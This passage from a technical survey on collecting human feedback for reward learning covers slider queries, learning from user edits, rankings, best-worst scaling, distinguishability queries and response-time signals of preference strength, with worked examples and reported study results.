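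Some of that variation could be noise, but a second part of the study suggests that much of it is real. Participants compared pairs of faces and said whether each block of four comparisons was equally difficult throughout. For 72 participants, the researchers first used one distance for everybody, then distances based on each person's own slider answers. The participant's judgment changed in 77 blocks, and in 52 of these it changed to "equally difficult". The researchers acknowledge that practice may explain part of the improvement, because the personal distances always came second. They did not test whether people give the same slider answer twice, so the study gives no value for ν², which is needed to choose m.

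### Regressing the other way round

Chen and colleagues avoided the inverted form in their study of colour vision. They divided the threshold by the squared stop and fitted

y/g² ≈ ⟨a aᵀ, Σ⟩

The measuring matrix is now a aᵀ, which the researcher chooses, and the answer is back on the other side of the equation. The noise multiplies the true value by y/(y + η). Chen and colleagues prove that this estimate also converges to a rescaled Σ, with the factor E[y/(y + η)] in place of c. With η at 0.2 or -0.2, the factor is 1.04, so a weight of 4 comes out as 4.17. The error relative to the rescaled Σ falls with the square root of the number of answers. Chen and colleagues needed the direction of an ellipse's long axis, which rescaling doesn't change.

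Their proof requires the noise to be strictly smaller than y, because otherwise an annotator could stop exactly at the reference, making y/g² infinite. This form is therefore sensitive to early stops, while the inverted form is sensitive to late ones. The table shows the weight each form gives a single feature whose true weight is 4, when nine annotators stop correctly at 0.5 and a tenth stops elsewhere.

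| Tenth stop | Inverted form | Inverted form, squared stops truncated at 1 | Chen and colleagues' form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.05 (far too early) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 43.6 |
| 5 (far too late) | 0.04 | 2.1 | 3.6 |

The inverted form is safer if anchoring makes people stop early, while the other form is safer if some annotators drag the slider to the end without looking. Chen and colleagues' form also doesn't divide by aᵀΣa, so directions that change little the annotator notices cause no particular problem, and it doesn't obviously require a rank above 8. But their theorem covers only two-dimensional colours, and Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) list the extension to more dimensions as an open question in slides for a talk on the work.

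Xu and colleagues used this form in their error-free comparison with ordinal queries, so that comparison gives no evidence of how well repeats and truncation work.

### Choosing the directions

All the guarantees for both forms assume random directions, though even the colour study used 20 evenly spaced ones. The scale-only result, however, holds for any directions fixed in advance, provided they are varied enough to determine Σ.

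Badly chosen directions can leave part of Σ unknown. If every slider changes each feature by the same amount, up or down, no number of answers can separate the features' weights. In the two-feature example, directions (1, 1) and (1, -1) reveal that the weights add up to 4.25, but not which is larger. Huang and Li (2026), in *Low-Rank Matrix Recovery via Heavy-Tailed Quadratic Sampling*, rule out such measurements for this reason. They prove that a number of measurements proportional to the rank times the number of features is enough even when the directions have fairly heavy tails. Their theorem doesn't extend to the inverted form, because it assumes that the measuring matrix is fixed before the answer arrives. It also requires complex-valued directions, while a slider's directions are real.

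Choosing directions well could greatly reduce the number of answers needed, for example by avoiding directions in which earlier answers show that the person notices almost no difference. Xu and colleagues expect targeted directions to help but have not tested them. A proof is difficult because targeted directions would depend on earlier answers and their noise, a problem that Chen and colleagues also list as open.

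No one has established the smallest number of answers that any method would need, either. Xu and colleagues leave open whether the slower high-noise rate is unavoidable. The scale-only result suggests that it can be avoided, at least when the noise is independent of the direction, because a single correction at the end can replace the repeats. For the rank-10 matrix in the comparison with ordinal queries, even perfect annotators would have to give about 455 answers, one for each independent number in the matrix, and no one knows how many more real annotators would have to give.

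## Correcting or editing the output itself

An annotator can improve an output instead of judging it, for example by rewriting a reply, pushing a robot's arm onto a better path or brightening a photograph. In a PAQ, by contrast, the annotator marks a boundary. People who use AI writing tools already correct the output for their own purposes, so developers can collect these corrections without hiring annotators.

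### An edit as a comparison

Developers usually take an edit to mean that the edited version is at least as good as the original. They put the two versions into the Bradley-Terry formula as if the annotator had seen both and chosen the edited one.

With an edit, unlike an ordinary comparison, the preferred version is known in advance, so the information comes from which of many possible changes the annotator made. If the annotator cuts a 300-word reply to 200 words and keeps its content, length was probably the problem. An ordinary comparison would have left that reason unclear.

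The standard reading uses only part of the information in a correction. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) formally describe a correction as a choice among all possible corrections, which would suggest that the annotator's version beats every other, but they record only that it beats the original. That is the safer assumption, because few people keep editing until they reach the best possible version.

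### Small improvements are enough

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) showed that a program can learn to produce nearly ideal items even if users never give it an ideal one. In coactive learning, the program shows an item, the user returns a better one, and the program adjusts its estimate of what the user wants. In one of the paper's examples, a film service recommends film A, but the user browses and rents film B. B suits this person better than A, though the collection may hold something better still.

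They assume that utility is a weighted sum of measurable features and that the program doesn't know the weights. It starts with weights of zero, always shows the item with the highest estimated utility, and after each edit calculates

new weights = old weights + features(edited) - features(original)

Suppose a program drafts emails. One feature is 1 for a short email and -1 for a long one, and another is 1 for a friendly email and -1 for a formal one. The user's true weights are 2 for shortness and 1 for friendliness. The program starts with weights of zero, so all drafts tie, and it happens to write a long, formal one. The user shortens it, which adds (2, 0) to the program's weights. The next draft is short but still formal. The user makes it friendlier, which adds (0, 2), and from then on every draft is short and friendly.

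The program's weights are now (2, 2), but the true weights are (2, 1). It hasn't learned that this person cares more about length than tone, and it never will from these emails, because its drafts are already right and the person won't edit them. Asking the person to choose between a short, formal email and a long, friendly one would have revealed this preference.

Regret is the gap in utility between the best possible item and the one the program showed. If every edit closes at least a fraction α of that gap, Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that after T rounds

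average regret ≤ 2R‖w‖ / (α√T)

R is the maximum length of an item's feature vector, and ‖w‖ is the length of the true weight vector. In the email example, the first edit raises utility from -3 to 1 out of a maximum of 3, which closes two-thirds of the gap, and the second edit closes the rest. With α at two-thirds, the bound on the average shortfall after 100 rounds is 0.95. The actual average is 0.08, because only the first two drafts fell short of the maximum.

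The proof bounds the length of the estimated weight vector. Each update adds a vector of length at most 2R, and its inner product with the current weights is never positive, because the program had already shown the item that scores highest under those weights. After T rounds, the estimate therefore has length at most 2R√T. The inner product of the estimate with the true weights equals the total utility that the user's edits have added, and it can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. So the total improvement grows at most as √T, and the average improvement per round shrinks toward zero. Since each edit closes at least a fraction α of the utility gap between the shown item and the best one, the average gap shrinks toward zero too.

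Slight edits are enough for learning, but they require more rounds. If each edit closes a tenth of the gap to the best item, reaching the same bound takes 100 times as many rounds as when every edit goes straight to the best item. Some edits make the output worse or improve it too little. To account for these, the full bound adds their average shortfall divided by α, the fraction of the gap each edit is expected to close. This term does not shrink as the number of rounds T grows unless the bad edits become rarer. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no method can beat the 1/√T rate in general, even when every edit is perfect.

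To check whether real behaviour can supply such improvements, they reused records of 16 students who each answered ten questions with Google. They moved the results a student had clicked to the top of the list and treated the new list as the student's correction. According to five assessors' relevance rankings, the new list was better than Google's for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. The students were not trying to correct the list, so this is evidence about clicks, not deliberate edits. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) applies the same update to robot movements and requires the user's corrections to improve the movement only on average.

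Like a learned Mahalanobis distance, coactive learning depends on its features. If a user makes an email wittier and no feature records wit, the update is zero. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) points out that the method gives the user and the program access to all the features from the start, and tries to fix this by letting the user criticise examples as well as improve them.

### Learning a writer's preferences from edits

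Developers can also have a language model describe the change in words instead of using a list of features. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of this called PRELUDE and a method called CIPHER. A model drafts a summary or an email from a source text, and the user edits the draft. CIPHER then asks the model what preference would explain the edit and stores the answer, such as "bullet points", with the source text. For a new text, CIPHER finds up to five similar earlier texts, merges their stored preferences, and adds the result to the instructions for the next draft.

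Edit distance measures the user's effort as the smallest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the draft into the edited version. In the tests, another copy of GPT-4 played the user over 200 rounds, with hidden preferences that depended on the kind of text, such as question-and-answer style for film reviews. CIPHER cut the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a model that learned nothing. Even a model that knew the true preferences needed some edits. CIPHER avoided about 37% of the editing that this knowledge would have avoided for summaries, and about 78% for emails. Methods that learned a single preference for all kinds of text did worse on summaries than the model that learned nothing.

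In a small part of the study, three real people edited 20 drafts to fit a preference that the researchers had given them. Their edits to CIPHER's drafts totaled 211 tokens, compared with 98 for drafts written with the true preference. This tests whether people think the drafts fit a stated preference, but not whether a program can learn a person's own, unstated preferences.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, train the model itself on edits. They point out that one edit can serve as three kinds of data: the edited text is an example to imitate, the two versions form a preference pair, and the edit distance is a quantity to minimise. They tested the first two, with a language model simulating the user. A thorough user applied every hidden preference in each edit, and a partial user applied a random few. The table shows the average edit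 distance per draft, as a share of the draft's length, when a thorough user edited the trained models' drafts.

| Training data from the edits | Summaries, thorough user | Summaries, partial user | Emails, thorough user | Emails, partial user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edited text as an example | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
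| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

When the user only partly edited summaries, training a model to imitate the edited text was almost useless because it taught the model to write half-finished text. Preference pairs need only the direction of the change, and they lost little or nothing when edits were partial. But when the user edited summaries thoroughly, training on pairs alone left the model worse than no training. Using both kinds of data worked far better for summaries but gave no consistent gain for emails.

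Misra and colleagues also worked out a condition under which edits follow the Bradley-Terry formula. For two versions of a text, A and B, the rate at which people turn A into B, divided by the rate at which they turn B into A, must equal the probability that an ideal model would write B, divided by the probability that it would write A. The utility of a text is then proportional to minus the amount of editing that people would still do to it. Misra and colleagues assume this condition and leave testing it on people to future work.

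### People fix what is easy to fix

The condition does not account for the difference in effort between deleting a paragraph and writing one. Suppose a reply is equally good with or without a certain paragraph, and a model writes both versions equally often. If 30% of people who see the longer version delete the paragraph, and 5% of those who see the shorter version add it, the shorter version is preferred in 86% of the recorded pairs. A Bradley-Terry learner would score it 1.8 higher, although the two versions are equally good.

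The only substantial test of these methods on people editing to their own judgment suggests this danger is real. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, had people edit ten summaries of Wikipedia articles for young children or busy managers. For some participants, the program learned from earlier edits, either by listing the preferences it inferred or by using past edits as examples. In a matching simulation with GPT-4o as the user, it took only a single edit for both methods to beat a program that learned nothing.

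With 30 human participants, the drafts did not improve when the program used past edits as examples. They did improve when it listed preferences, but that group had only eight participants, all of whom seemed to have cut sentences with little or no rephrasing. Gröner and Chiou attribute the improvement mostly to fatigue and other flaws in the experiment, and conclude that learning from edits gave no benefit. People's edited summaries for children averaged 88 tokens, while those of GPT-4o, the simulated user, averaged 157, so GPT-4o was rewriting the drafts rather than trimming them as people did. The instructions asked participants not to take too long over each summary, which probably encouraged trimming.

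An unedited draft is just as hard to interpret, because it may be excellent or the user may not have bothered to change it. Gröner and Chiou excluded 16 people who left the first summary unchanged, assuming it always needed work, but some of them may have been satisfied with it. Participants also rated each draft before editing it. The correlation between rating and edit distance was only -0.32, so edit distance accounted for about a tenth of the variation in ratings. Edit distance also doesn't measure how important a correction is. Correcting a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg changes one number, while cutting a harmless closing paragraph can remove fifty words.

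Edited text also keeps much of the draft's style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited a language model's drafts to match their own style. The edits moved the texts towards the participants' unassisted writing, but the results were still closer in style to the model's writing, by 1.43 standard deviations. A model that treated these edited texts as the writers' ideals would mostly relearn its own style.

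Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, have the user write the text without seeing a draft. Their program writes its own version, compares the two, revises its description of the user's preferences, and tries again. It then drops any preference that the user's earlier texts don't support. They report 33% better writing than with CIPHER, which learns preferences from user edits, though GPT-4o played the user. A real user would have to write whole texts from scratch, which is less convenient than editing a draft.

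### Sliders that search for the best version

Images and sounds allow a different remedy, because a program can offer changes that all take the same effort. *Sequential Line Search for Efficient Visual Design Optimization by Crowds* (Koyama et al., 2017) treats a design, such as a photograph's colour settings, as a point in a space with one dimension per setting. A slider moves along a line through that space and can change all the settings at once. The person stops where the picture looks best, and the program records that they preferred this point to the ends of the line. It uses all the answers so far to predict which designs people will like, then draws the next line from the best point found to another promising one.

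The choice of line matters when settings interact. Suppose a photograph's utility is 1.6bc - b² - c², where b is brightness and c is contrast, so the best setting is 0 for both. The search starts with both at 1. If the person adjusts brightness alone, the best stop is 0.8. Adjusting contrast alone then gives 0.64. If the person keeps alternating, the tenth adjustment still leaves contrast at 0.11. A slider that lowers both together reaches the best photograph in one stop.

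*Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison and colleagues, 2020) also has people adjust one dimension at a time, but with a different aim. One person moves a slider for, say, the pitch of one note in a chord until the chord sounds most pleasant. The next person adjusts another note in that chord, and so on through many people. The response model assumes that each person chooses a slider position with probability proportional to exp(utility). Under this model, with the photograph above and contrast at 1, the brightness people choose would centre on 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.71.

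Gibbs sampling redraws one coordinate at a time, given the current values of the others. If people follow the response model, the chain works the same way, and in the long run each item appears with a frequency proportional to exp(utility). An item whose utility is higher by 1 appears about 2.7 times as often, which matches the odds Bradley-Terry gives it in a direct choice. Researchers can therefore use the chain to estimate how much better some items are than others, and to find several separate favourites where a search for one best design would find only one.

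When several people answer each step and the program averages their answers, the results cluster more tightly. Averaging ten people would cut the standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.22, and with enough people the chain becomes a search for the best item. Harrison and colleagues used the method for colours, chords, emotional speech and faces. On colours, it clearly outperformed a similar chain built from choices between two items.

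Both methods limit the person to changes that the program can offer and, like the PAQ, need items that vary smoothly. A chain also combines choices from many people, so its results describe the group and may not match any one member's preferences.

### Corrections against comparisons

Metz and colleagues tested corrections against five other types of feedback in ten simulated environments: six in which a simulated body learns to move, one with a robot arm and three with traffic. For each type they generated 10,000 pieces of feedback. Most concerned segments of up to 50 steps of behaviour. The types were:

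- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons between two segments
- demonstrations of good behaviour
- corrections of a segment
- descriptions, which give a value to a group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons between two such descriptions

The experiment had no human participants. To produce a correction, a program reset the simulation to the start of a segment, let trained expert programs act from there, and kept the best attempt if it received more reward than the original. The reward model then learned from the original and the correction using the Bradley-Terry formula, just as it did from comparisons.

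When feedback was error-free, no type was best in every environment. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally trained the best agents, and other types matched or beat ordinary comparisons in various environments. In the movement tasks, reward models trained on corrections agreed less with the true reward than those trained on comparisons. Metz and colleagues attribute this to the corrections coming from expert programs rather than directly from the true reward. However, agreement with the true reward only weakly predicted how well the trained agents performed. In a preliminary trial on one movement task, corrections were the worst single type, and mixtures that left them out did better.

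Noise considerably reduced how well models trained on comparisons agreed with the true reward. With corrections, moderate noise sometimes improved the trained agents, perhaps because it kept the reward model from relying on nearly equal pairs. But the noise consisted of flipped labels, which occasionally ranked the original above its correction. Human errors would differ, since people make corrections that are pointless, incomplete or aimed at the wrong fault. When Metz and colleagues reduced the amount of feedback, performance fell for all types, but relatively little for comparisons.

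The test also counts one correction as one comparison, although 10,000 corrections of 50 steps each amount to 500,000 steps of expert control. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) note in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that coactive feedback has sped up learning in earlier work but demands more mental effort.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that comparisons between all possible paths of behaviour narrow down the reward at least as much as all possible corrections do. Their proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the teacher can give unlimited answers without errors. Each answer then rules out every set of weights that would reverse it. A correction compares two paths that begin in the same state, whereas a comparison can involve any two paths, so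 every correction is also a possible comparison. Comparisons narrow down the reward further only if there are at least two starting states and some ranking of paths across them doesn't already follow from the corrections.

The ordering also held in simulation with few answers. On one small grid, Larian and colleagues drew between 1 and 20 random queries of each type, and comparisons left fewer possible rewards than corrections for every number of queries. Additional corrections soon ruled out few further rewards, because they kept excluding similar sets of weights. But when a teacher who knew the true reward chose the most useful examples across many grids, both types led to nearly perfect behaviour on new grids.

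For language models, comparisons may lose their theoretical advantage over corrections. If the prompt is treated as the starting state, annotators who compare two replies to the same prompt are comparing paths with the same start, just as they do when they correct a reply. Comparisons would rule out more than corrections only if annotators also compared replies to different prompts, which they seldom do.

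## Ranking several outputs and reporting the strength of a preference

Annotators who compare two replies to a prompt have already read the prompt and thought about what a good reply needs. A developer can get more out of that effort by showing them more replies and asking for a ranking, or by asking how much better the preferred reply is. Kaufmann and colleagues list rankings and pairwise comparisons among the most frequent types of feedback in their survey. The strength of a preference is harder to ask about because people have no natural unit for it.

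### A ranking as a series of choices

A ranking query asks for an order of three or more items. Researchers usually describe the answer with the Plackett-Luce model, which goes back to work by Duncan Luce in 1959 and Robin Plackett in 1975. It treats a ranking as repeated choice: the annotator picks the best item, then the best of those that remain, and continues until one is left. At each step, the chance that item i comes next is

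P(i next) = exp(u(i)) / Σ exp(u(j))

where the sum runs over all the items that the annotator has not yet placed, including i. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of these chances.

Suppose replies A, B, C and D have utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0. A comes first with probability 64%, B then comes second with probability 67%, and C then beats D with probability 73%. Multiplying these gives the ranking A, B, C, D a probability of 31%, the highest of the 24 possible orders. As with comparisons, the loss for training a reward model is the negative logarithm of the ranking's probability, here 1.16.

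With two items, Plackett-Luce is the Bradley-Terry model. In a longer ranking, A still ends up above B with the same 73% probability as in a direct comparison, whatever other items are shown. Real people may not behave this way. Canal and colleagues suggested that extra items change which kind of similarity people judge, and extra replies could likewise change which qualities annotators look for. The model also assumes that people pick the best item first, then the best of the rest, and so on. If A has utility 2 and B and C both have 0, the order A, B, C has a probability of 39% under this assumption, and 41% if annotators apply the same rule in reverse and remove the worst first.

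### What four items can tell a learner

The table compares queries about four items with an ordinary pairwise comparison. The last column gives the number of separate comparisons, spread evenly over the six pairs, that would measure the utilities as precisely as one query. These numbers come from the Plackett-Luce formula for items with nearly equal utilities. For the best-and-worst query, the calculation assumes that the annotator picks the best item and then the worst of the other three.

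| Query | Possible answers | Most bits | Worth in separate comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two items | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pick the best of four | 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Pick the best and the worst of four | 12 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Rank all four | 24 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Compare all six pairs separately | 64 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Ranking four items can therefore give more than twice as much information as comparing them in two pairs. Ranking also takes longer, so the table doesn't show which query makes better use of an annotator's time.

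A ranking of four outputs implies an answer for each of the six pairs, yet it is worth only 3.8 separate comparisons. One reason is that the answers constrain each other. Once the learner knows that A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, the other three answers follow. Six separate answers can combine in 64 ways, but only 24 of these are consistent with a ranking. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

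The errors within a ranking are also linked. If an annotator overlooks a wrong dose in reply D and ranks D first, all three pairs that contain D are wrong. If the six pairs were compared separately, different annotators could see D, and some might notice the dose.

Developers who split a ranking into pairs can still learn the right utilities. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that fitting Bradley-Terry to all the pairs estimates the same utilities as fitting Plackett-Luce to the whole ranking. But the pairs are not independent evidence, and a program that counts six answers where there are at most 3.8 will be too confident in its estimates.

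To collect comparisons faster for InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI had annotators rank four to nine replies to each prompt. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it matched the training answers too closely to predict new ones well. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training example solved this. It also saved computing, because the model had to score each reply only once.

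Rankings have not replaced pairs. In 2025, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues still described standard RLHF as collecting only a choice between two outputs, and Tülu 3 uses pairs. The companies that train the strongest models publish little about how they ask for human feedback, so it is unclear how many collected rankings in 2026.

### Building an order from pairwise answers

A person ranking several long outputs has to keep them all in mind. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by asking the person to compare only two robot movements at a time, while a program infers further preferences from the answers. In the more successful of its two methods, the person compares each new movement with the best one so far. If they prefer A to B and then C to A, the program also records that they prefer C to B.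 If they then prefer C to D, the program infers nothing about how D compares with A or B.

Hwang and colleagues prove that comparing each new movement with the best one so far yields nearly two ranked pairs per answer on average over a long series. Ten answers give about 16 pairs, while comparing each new movement with the previous one gives about 13. On simulated benchmarks, keeping the best movement for comparison raised the average reward by 29% in tasks where robots learn to move around, and the average success rate by 25% in tasks where they handle objects. Hwang and colleagues also report significant improvements with real people, including in user satisfaction.

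The inferred pairs add no bits, since each answer still carries at most one. They also barely constrain the reward model further. It gives every movement a single score, so if it puts C above A and A above B, it already puts C above B. Training on the extra pair pushes the scores of C and B further apart. This is sensible if annotators never err, as the proofs assume, but one mistaken answer can produce several mistaken pairs. Some of the gain may also come from asking different questions, since the method always shows people the best movement so far.

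### Only the best and the worst

Best-worst scaling asks for the best and the worst item in a set and leaves the middle unordered. If an annotator marks A as best of four and D as worst, five of the six pairs follow, and only B against C remains open. A simple score for each item is then

score = (times picked as best - times picked as worst) / times shown

An item that appears in eight sets, and that annotators pick as best five times and as worst once, scores 0.5.

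Haider, Perschl and Rehbein (2025), in *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling*, used this method on reports from 1845, in which Bavarian foresters described how common various animals were. To place 1,000 of these short texts on a scale of abundance, they put each one in eight sets of four, which made 2,000 sets. Three language models answered all of them, and seven graduate students each answered 50 as a check.

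Haider and colleagues measured agreement between people with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.59 for the best text, 0.60 for the worst and 0.43 for both together. If every position is equally likely, two people picked the same best text about 69% of the time, and the same best and worst about 48% of the time. An answer with 12 possible values gives people more ways to disagree than a choice between two, so best-worst scaling will yield less than its full 3.6 bits in practice. The two larger language models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other.

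The score doesn't account for the strength of the other texts in a set, as Plackett-Luce would, so a good text that happens to share its sets with better ones scores badly. With eight appearances per text, the score can take only 17 values, so many of the 1,000 texts must tie. These texts are mostly three to ten words long. Four replies from a language model would take far more reading, and the agreement figures may not apply to them.

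### When the size of the gap matters

Rankings and choices don't directly measure how much better one item is than another. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues give the example of an AI system that can take a safe, mediocre action or a risky one that is usually good and occasionally catastrophic. Suppose the risky action succeeds 95% of the time, and success is better than the mediocre result by 1. If the catastrophe is worse than the mediocre result by 10, the risky action gains 0.45 on average compared with the safe one. If the catastrophe is worse by 50, the risky action loses 1.55 on average. The three outcomes have the same order in both cases, so a learner that knows only the order can't tell which action is better.

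Preference strength also helps a learner predict answers it has not collected. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, the learner can infer that they prefer B to C.

The Bradley-Terry model can recover some of the strength of a preference by pooling many similar pairs. A single answer doesn't limit the predicted gap between the two outputs' scores, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.13 at a gap of 2 to 0.02 at a gap of 4.

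### Which pair is easier to judge

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, ask for strength by letting people avoid the harder question. In a distinguishability query, the annotator sees two pairs of robot movements, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and then picks the better movement in that pair only. If the annotator chooses the pair A and B and prefers A, the learner records

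u(A) - u(B) > |u(C) - u(D)|

Suppose A and B have utilities of 5 and 1, and C and D have utilities of 3 and 2. The gap between A and B is 4 and the gap between C and D is 1, so the answer is that the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference between C and D. A program can turn this answer into two linear inequalities, u(A) + u(D) > u(B) + u(C) and u(A) + u(C) > u(B) + u(D), which here are 7 > 4 and 8 > 3. Adding them gives u(A) > u(B), so they also imply that A is preferred to B.

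The distinguishability query has four possible answers, since the annotator can pick either item of either pair. It can therefore provide at most 2 bits, the same as two ordinary comparisons of the same four items. If the gap between A and B is plotted horizontally and the gap between C and D vertically, two ordinary comparisons show which quarter of the diagram the point lies in, with the axes as boundaries. The distinguishability query also divides the diagram into four equal parts, but along the diagonals. The learner finds out which gap is wider, but not which item is better in the other pair.

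Any gain must therefore come from the kind of information collected or from how easy the query is to answer. Comparisons from a perfectly consistent annotator reveal only the order of the items. But Suppes and Winet proved in 1955 that, for sufficiently varied sets of items, the order of the gaps between items determines the utilities themselves, apart from the zero point and the unit.

*DAPPER* (2025), which presents a method for teaching robots skills from preferences, tested how well people could judge which of two behaviours came closer to a stated target. Participants called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable, but they could tell every pair apart once the difference was large enough. A distinguishability query lets the annotator skip a pair of near-identical items as long as the other pair is clearer. The remaining hard cases are those in which the items in each pair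 differ by about the same amount. When both differences are large, the annotator has little reason to choose one pair over the other, but the learner still records a difference in preference strength that is mostly noise.

Feng and colleagues also devised a way of choosing the two pairs that balances how informative the question is against how easy it is. They tested the query on tasks where robots learn to move or to manipulate objects. *Comparing Comparisons* reports faster learning than with earlier methods and questions that people found easier, with the clearest benefit in classical control tasks, where the system has to weigh uncertain outcomes and so needs to know the size of each gap. A fair test compares one distinguishability query with two ordinary comparisons, because both require the annotator to watch four movements.

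The inequality holds only if the easier pair also has the wider gap in utility. Nadagouda and colleagues point out that people give unreliable answers about entirely dissimilar pairs as well as nearly identical ones. A brilliant poem and a mediocre proof may differ widely in quality and still be hard to compare. Hidden errors cause a worse problem. An annotator who misses the wrong dose in one of two similar medical replies will call some other pair easier, and the learner will infer that the medical replies have the narrower gap.

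### "Much better" and "slightly better"

Annotators can report the strength of a preference directly by choosing among graded answers, such as "A is clearly better", "A is slightly better", and the same two for B. These four answers also give up to 2 bits, and the annotator reads two items instead of four. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues describe a finer version called scale feedback, in which the annotator moves a slider between the two items and the program treats the slider's position as proportional to the difference in utility.

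A developer then has to decide what a grade means for the reward model's loss. One option is a soft label, which replaces the certainty that A won with a target probability. The loss becomes

loss = -t·log(p) - (1 - t)·log(1 - p)

where p is the model's predicted probability that A wins and t is the target. If "clearly better" means a target of 90% and "slightly better" means 65%, the loss is lowest at gaps of 2.2 and 0.6. The grade now determines the gap, and predicting a wider one raises the loss.

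Another option is a margin, a number that the program subtracts from the predicted gap before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. For Llama 2, a language model released in 2023, Meta used larger margins when annotators had judged the replies more clearly different. A predicted gap of 1 has a loss of 0.31 without a margin, but 0.69 with a margin of 1, as if the model had predicted a tie. Larger margins therefore push the model towards wider gaps for clear preferences. However, the loss sets no upper limit on the gap, so a slight preference can also acquire a wide one.

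Both options require the developer to make up numbers, since no one knows whether a person who says "clearly" would choose the same reply 80% or 99% of the time, and the rate varies between people. Graded answers therefore bring back some of the miscalibration found in ratings. A distinguishability query avoids this because the annotator compares the two gaps directly.

A more cautious approach uses only the order of the grades. If the same annotator clearly preferred A to B and slightly preferred C to D, it treats the first gap as wider without assuming a size for either. ResponseRank (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues) works this way and can use any signal of preference strength that puts comparisons in order.

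### Speed as a sign of strength

Response time can indicate the strength of a preference without extra work from annotators, because people tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold before deciding. Evidence builds up faster when the options differ more in utility, so the person decides sooner.

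ResponseRank sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest instead of converting response times directly into utilities, because some people are quicker than others. It then applies the Plackett-Luce formula to this list, with whole comparisons in place of items and the predicted gap between winner and loser in place of utility. Each list ends with a dummy comparison whose gap is 0, so a model that predicts a negative gap, meaning that the losing item was better, makes the list less probable and increases the loss.

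For example, suppose an annotator makes three choices in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, and a model predicts gaps of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5 for them. This model gives the list a probability of 16%. A model that predicts the same gaps in the opposite order gives it 4%, so training favours the model whose gaps match the speeds. Both models fit equally well under Bradley-Terry, which ignores response times. For a list with only one comparison, the probability is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability, so developers can mix in data without response times.

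#### With simulated annotators

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on simulated annotators who worked at different speeds. Each of the 100 runs used 50 training comparisons between random items with 20 features. The table shows how often the trained models predicted new choices correctly under three ways of simulating choices and response times.

| Simulated choices and times | Bradley-Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank with shuffled times |
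|---|---|---|---|
| No errors and no noise | 77.7% | 82.1% | 69.1% |
| Bradley-Terry choices, noisy times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 69.1% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 76.3% | 77.7% | 67.2% |

ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. It also predicted the sizes of the gaps better, raising the correlation between true and predicted sizes from 0.53 to 0.67 in the error-free case and from 0.50 to 0.56 with the drift-diffusion model, the most realistic of the three.

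In the last column, where response times contain no information about preference strength, ResponseRank was well below Bradley-Terry. Kaufmann and colleagues call the method robust because these models still did better than chance, but a developer with such response times would do better to ignore them.

Another method in this experiment used a fixed formula to convert each response time into a gap. When all the simulated annotators had the same speed and the formula was exactly right, it reached 83.2%, slightly more than ResponseRank. When their speeds differed, it fell to 64.2%. This supports sorting within each annotator's answers instead of using the raw times.

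In a second simulation, Kaufmann and colleagues trained agents on three tasks in which a simulated body learns to move and one in which a car merges into traffic. They calculated the strength of each preference from the true reward, so the ranking of preferences by strength contained no errors. Without added noise, agents trained with ResponseRank finished with a higher average reward than those trained with Bradley-Terry in three of the four tasks. Each result comes from only five runs, and many of the differences are within the margin of error.

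#### With real annotators

For language models, Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of replies and four judgments per pair, from 227 people in total. The annotators also marked each preference as clear or slight, and the dataset records how long they took. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on one randomly chosen judgment per pair and dropped ties, which made up about a quarter of the judgments. They repeated the training 30 times and tested the models on RewardBench 2, a separate test of whether reward models score better replies higher.

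| What determines the order of the gaps | Extra demand on annotators | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Bradley-Terry) | None | 52.6% |
| Random order | None | 47.7% |
| Response time | None | 47.2% |
| Clear or slight preference | One more answer per comparison | 53.2% |
| Agreement among four people | Three more people per comparison | 55.6% |

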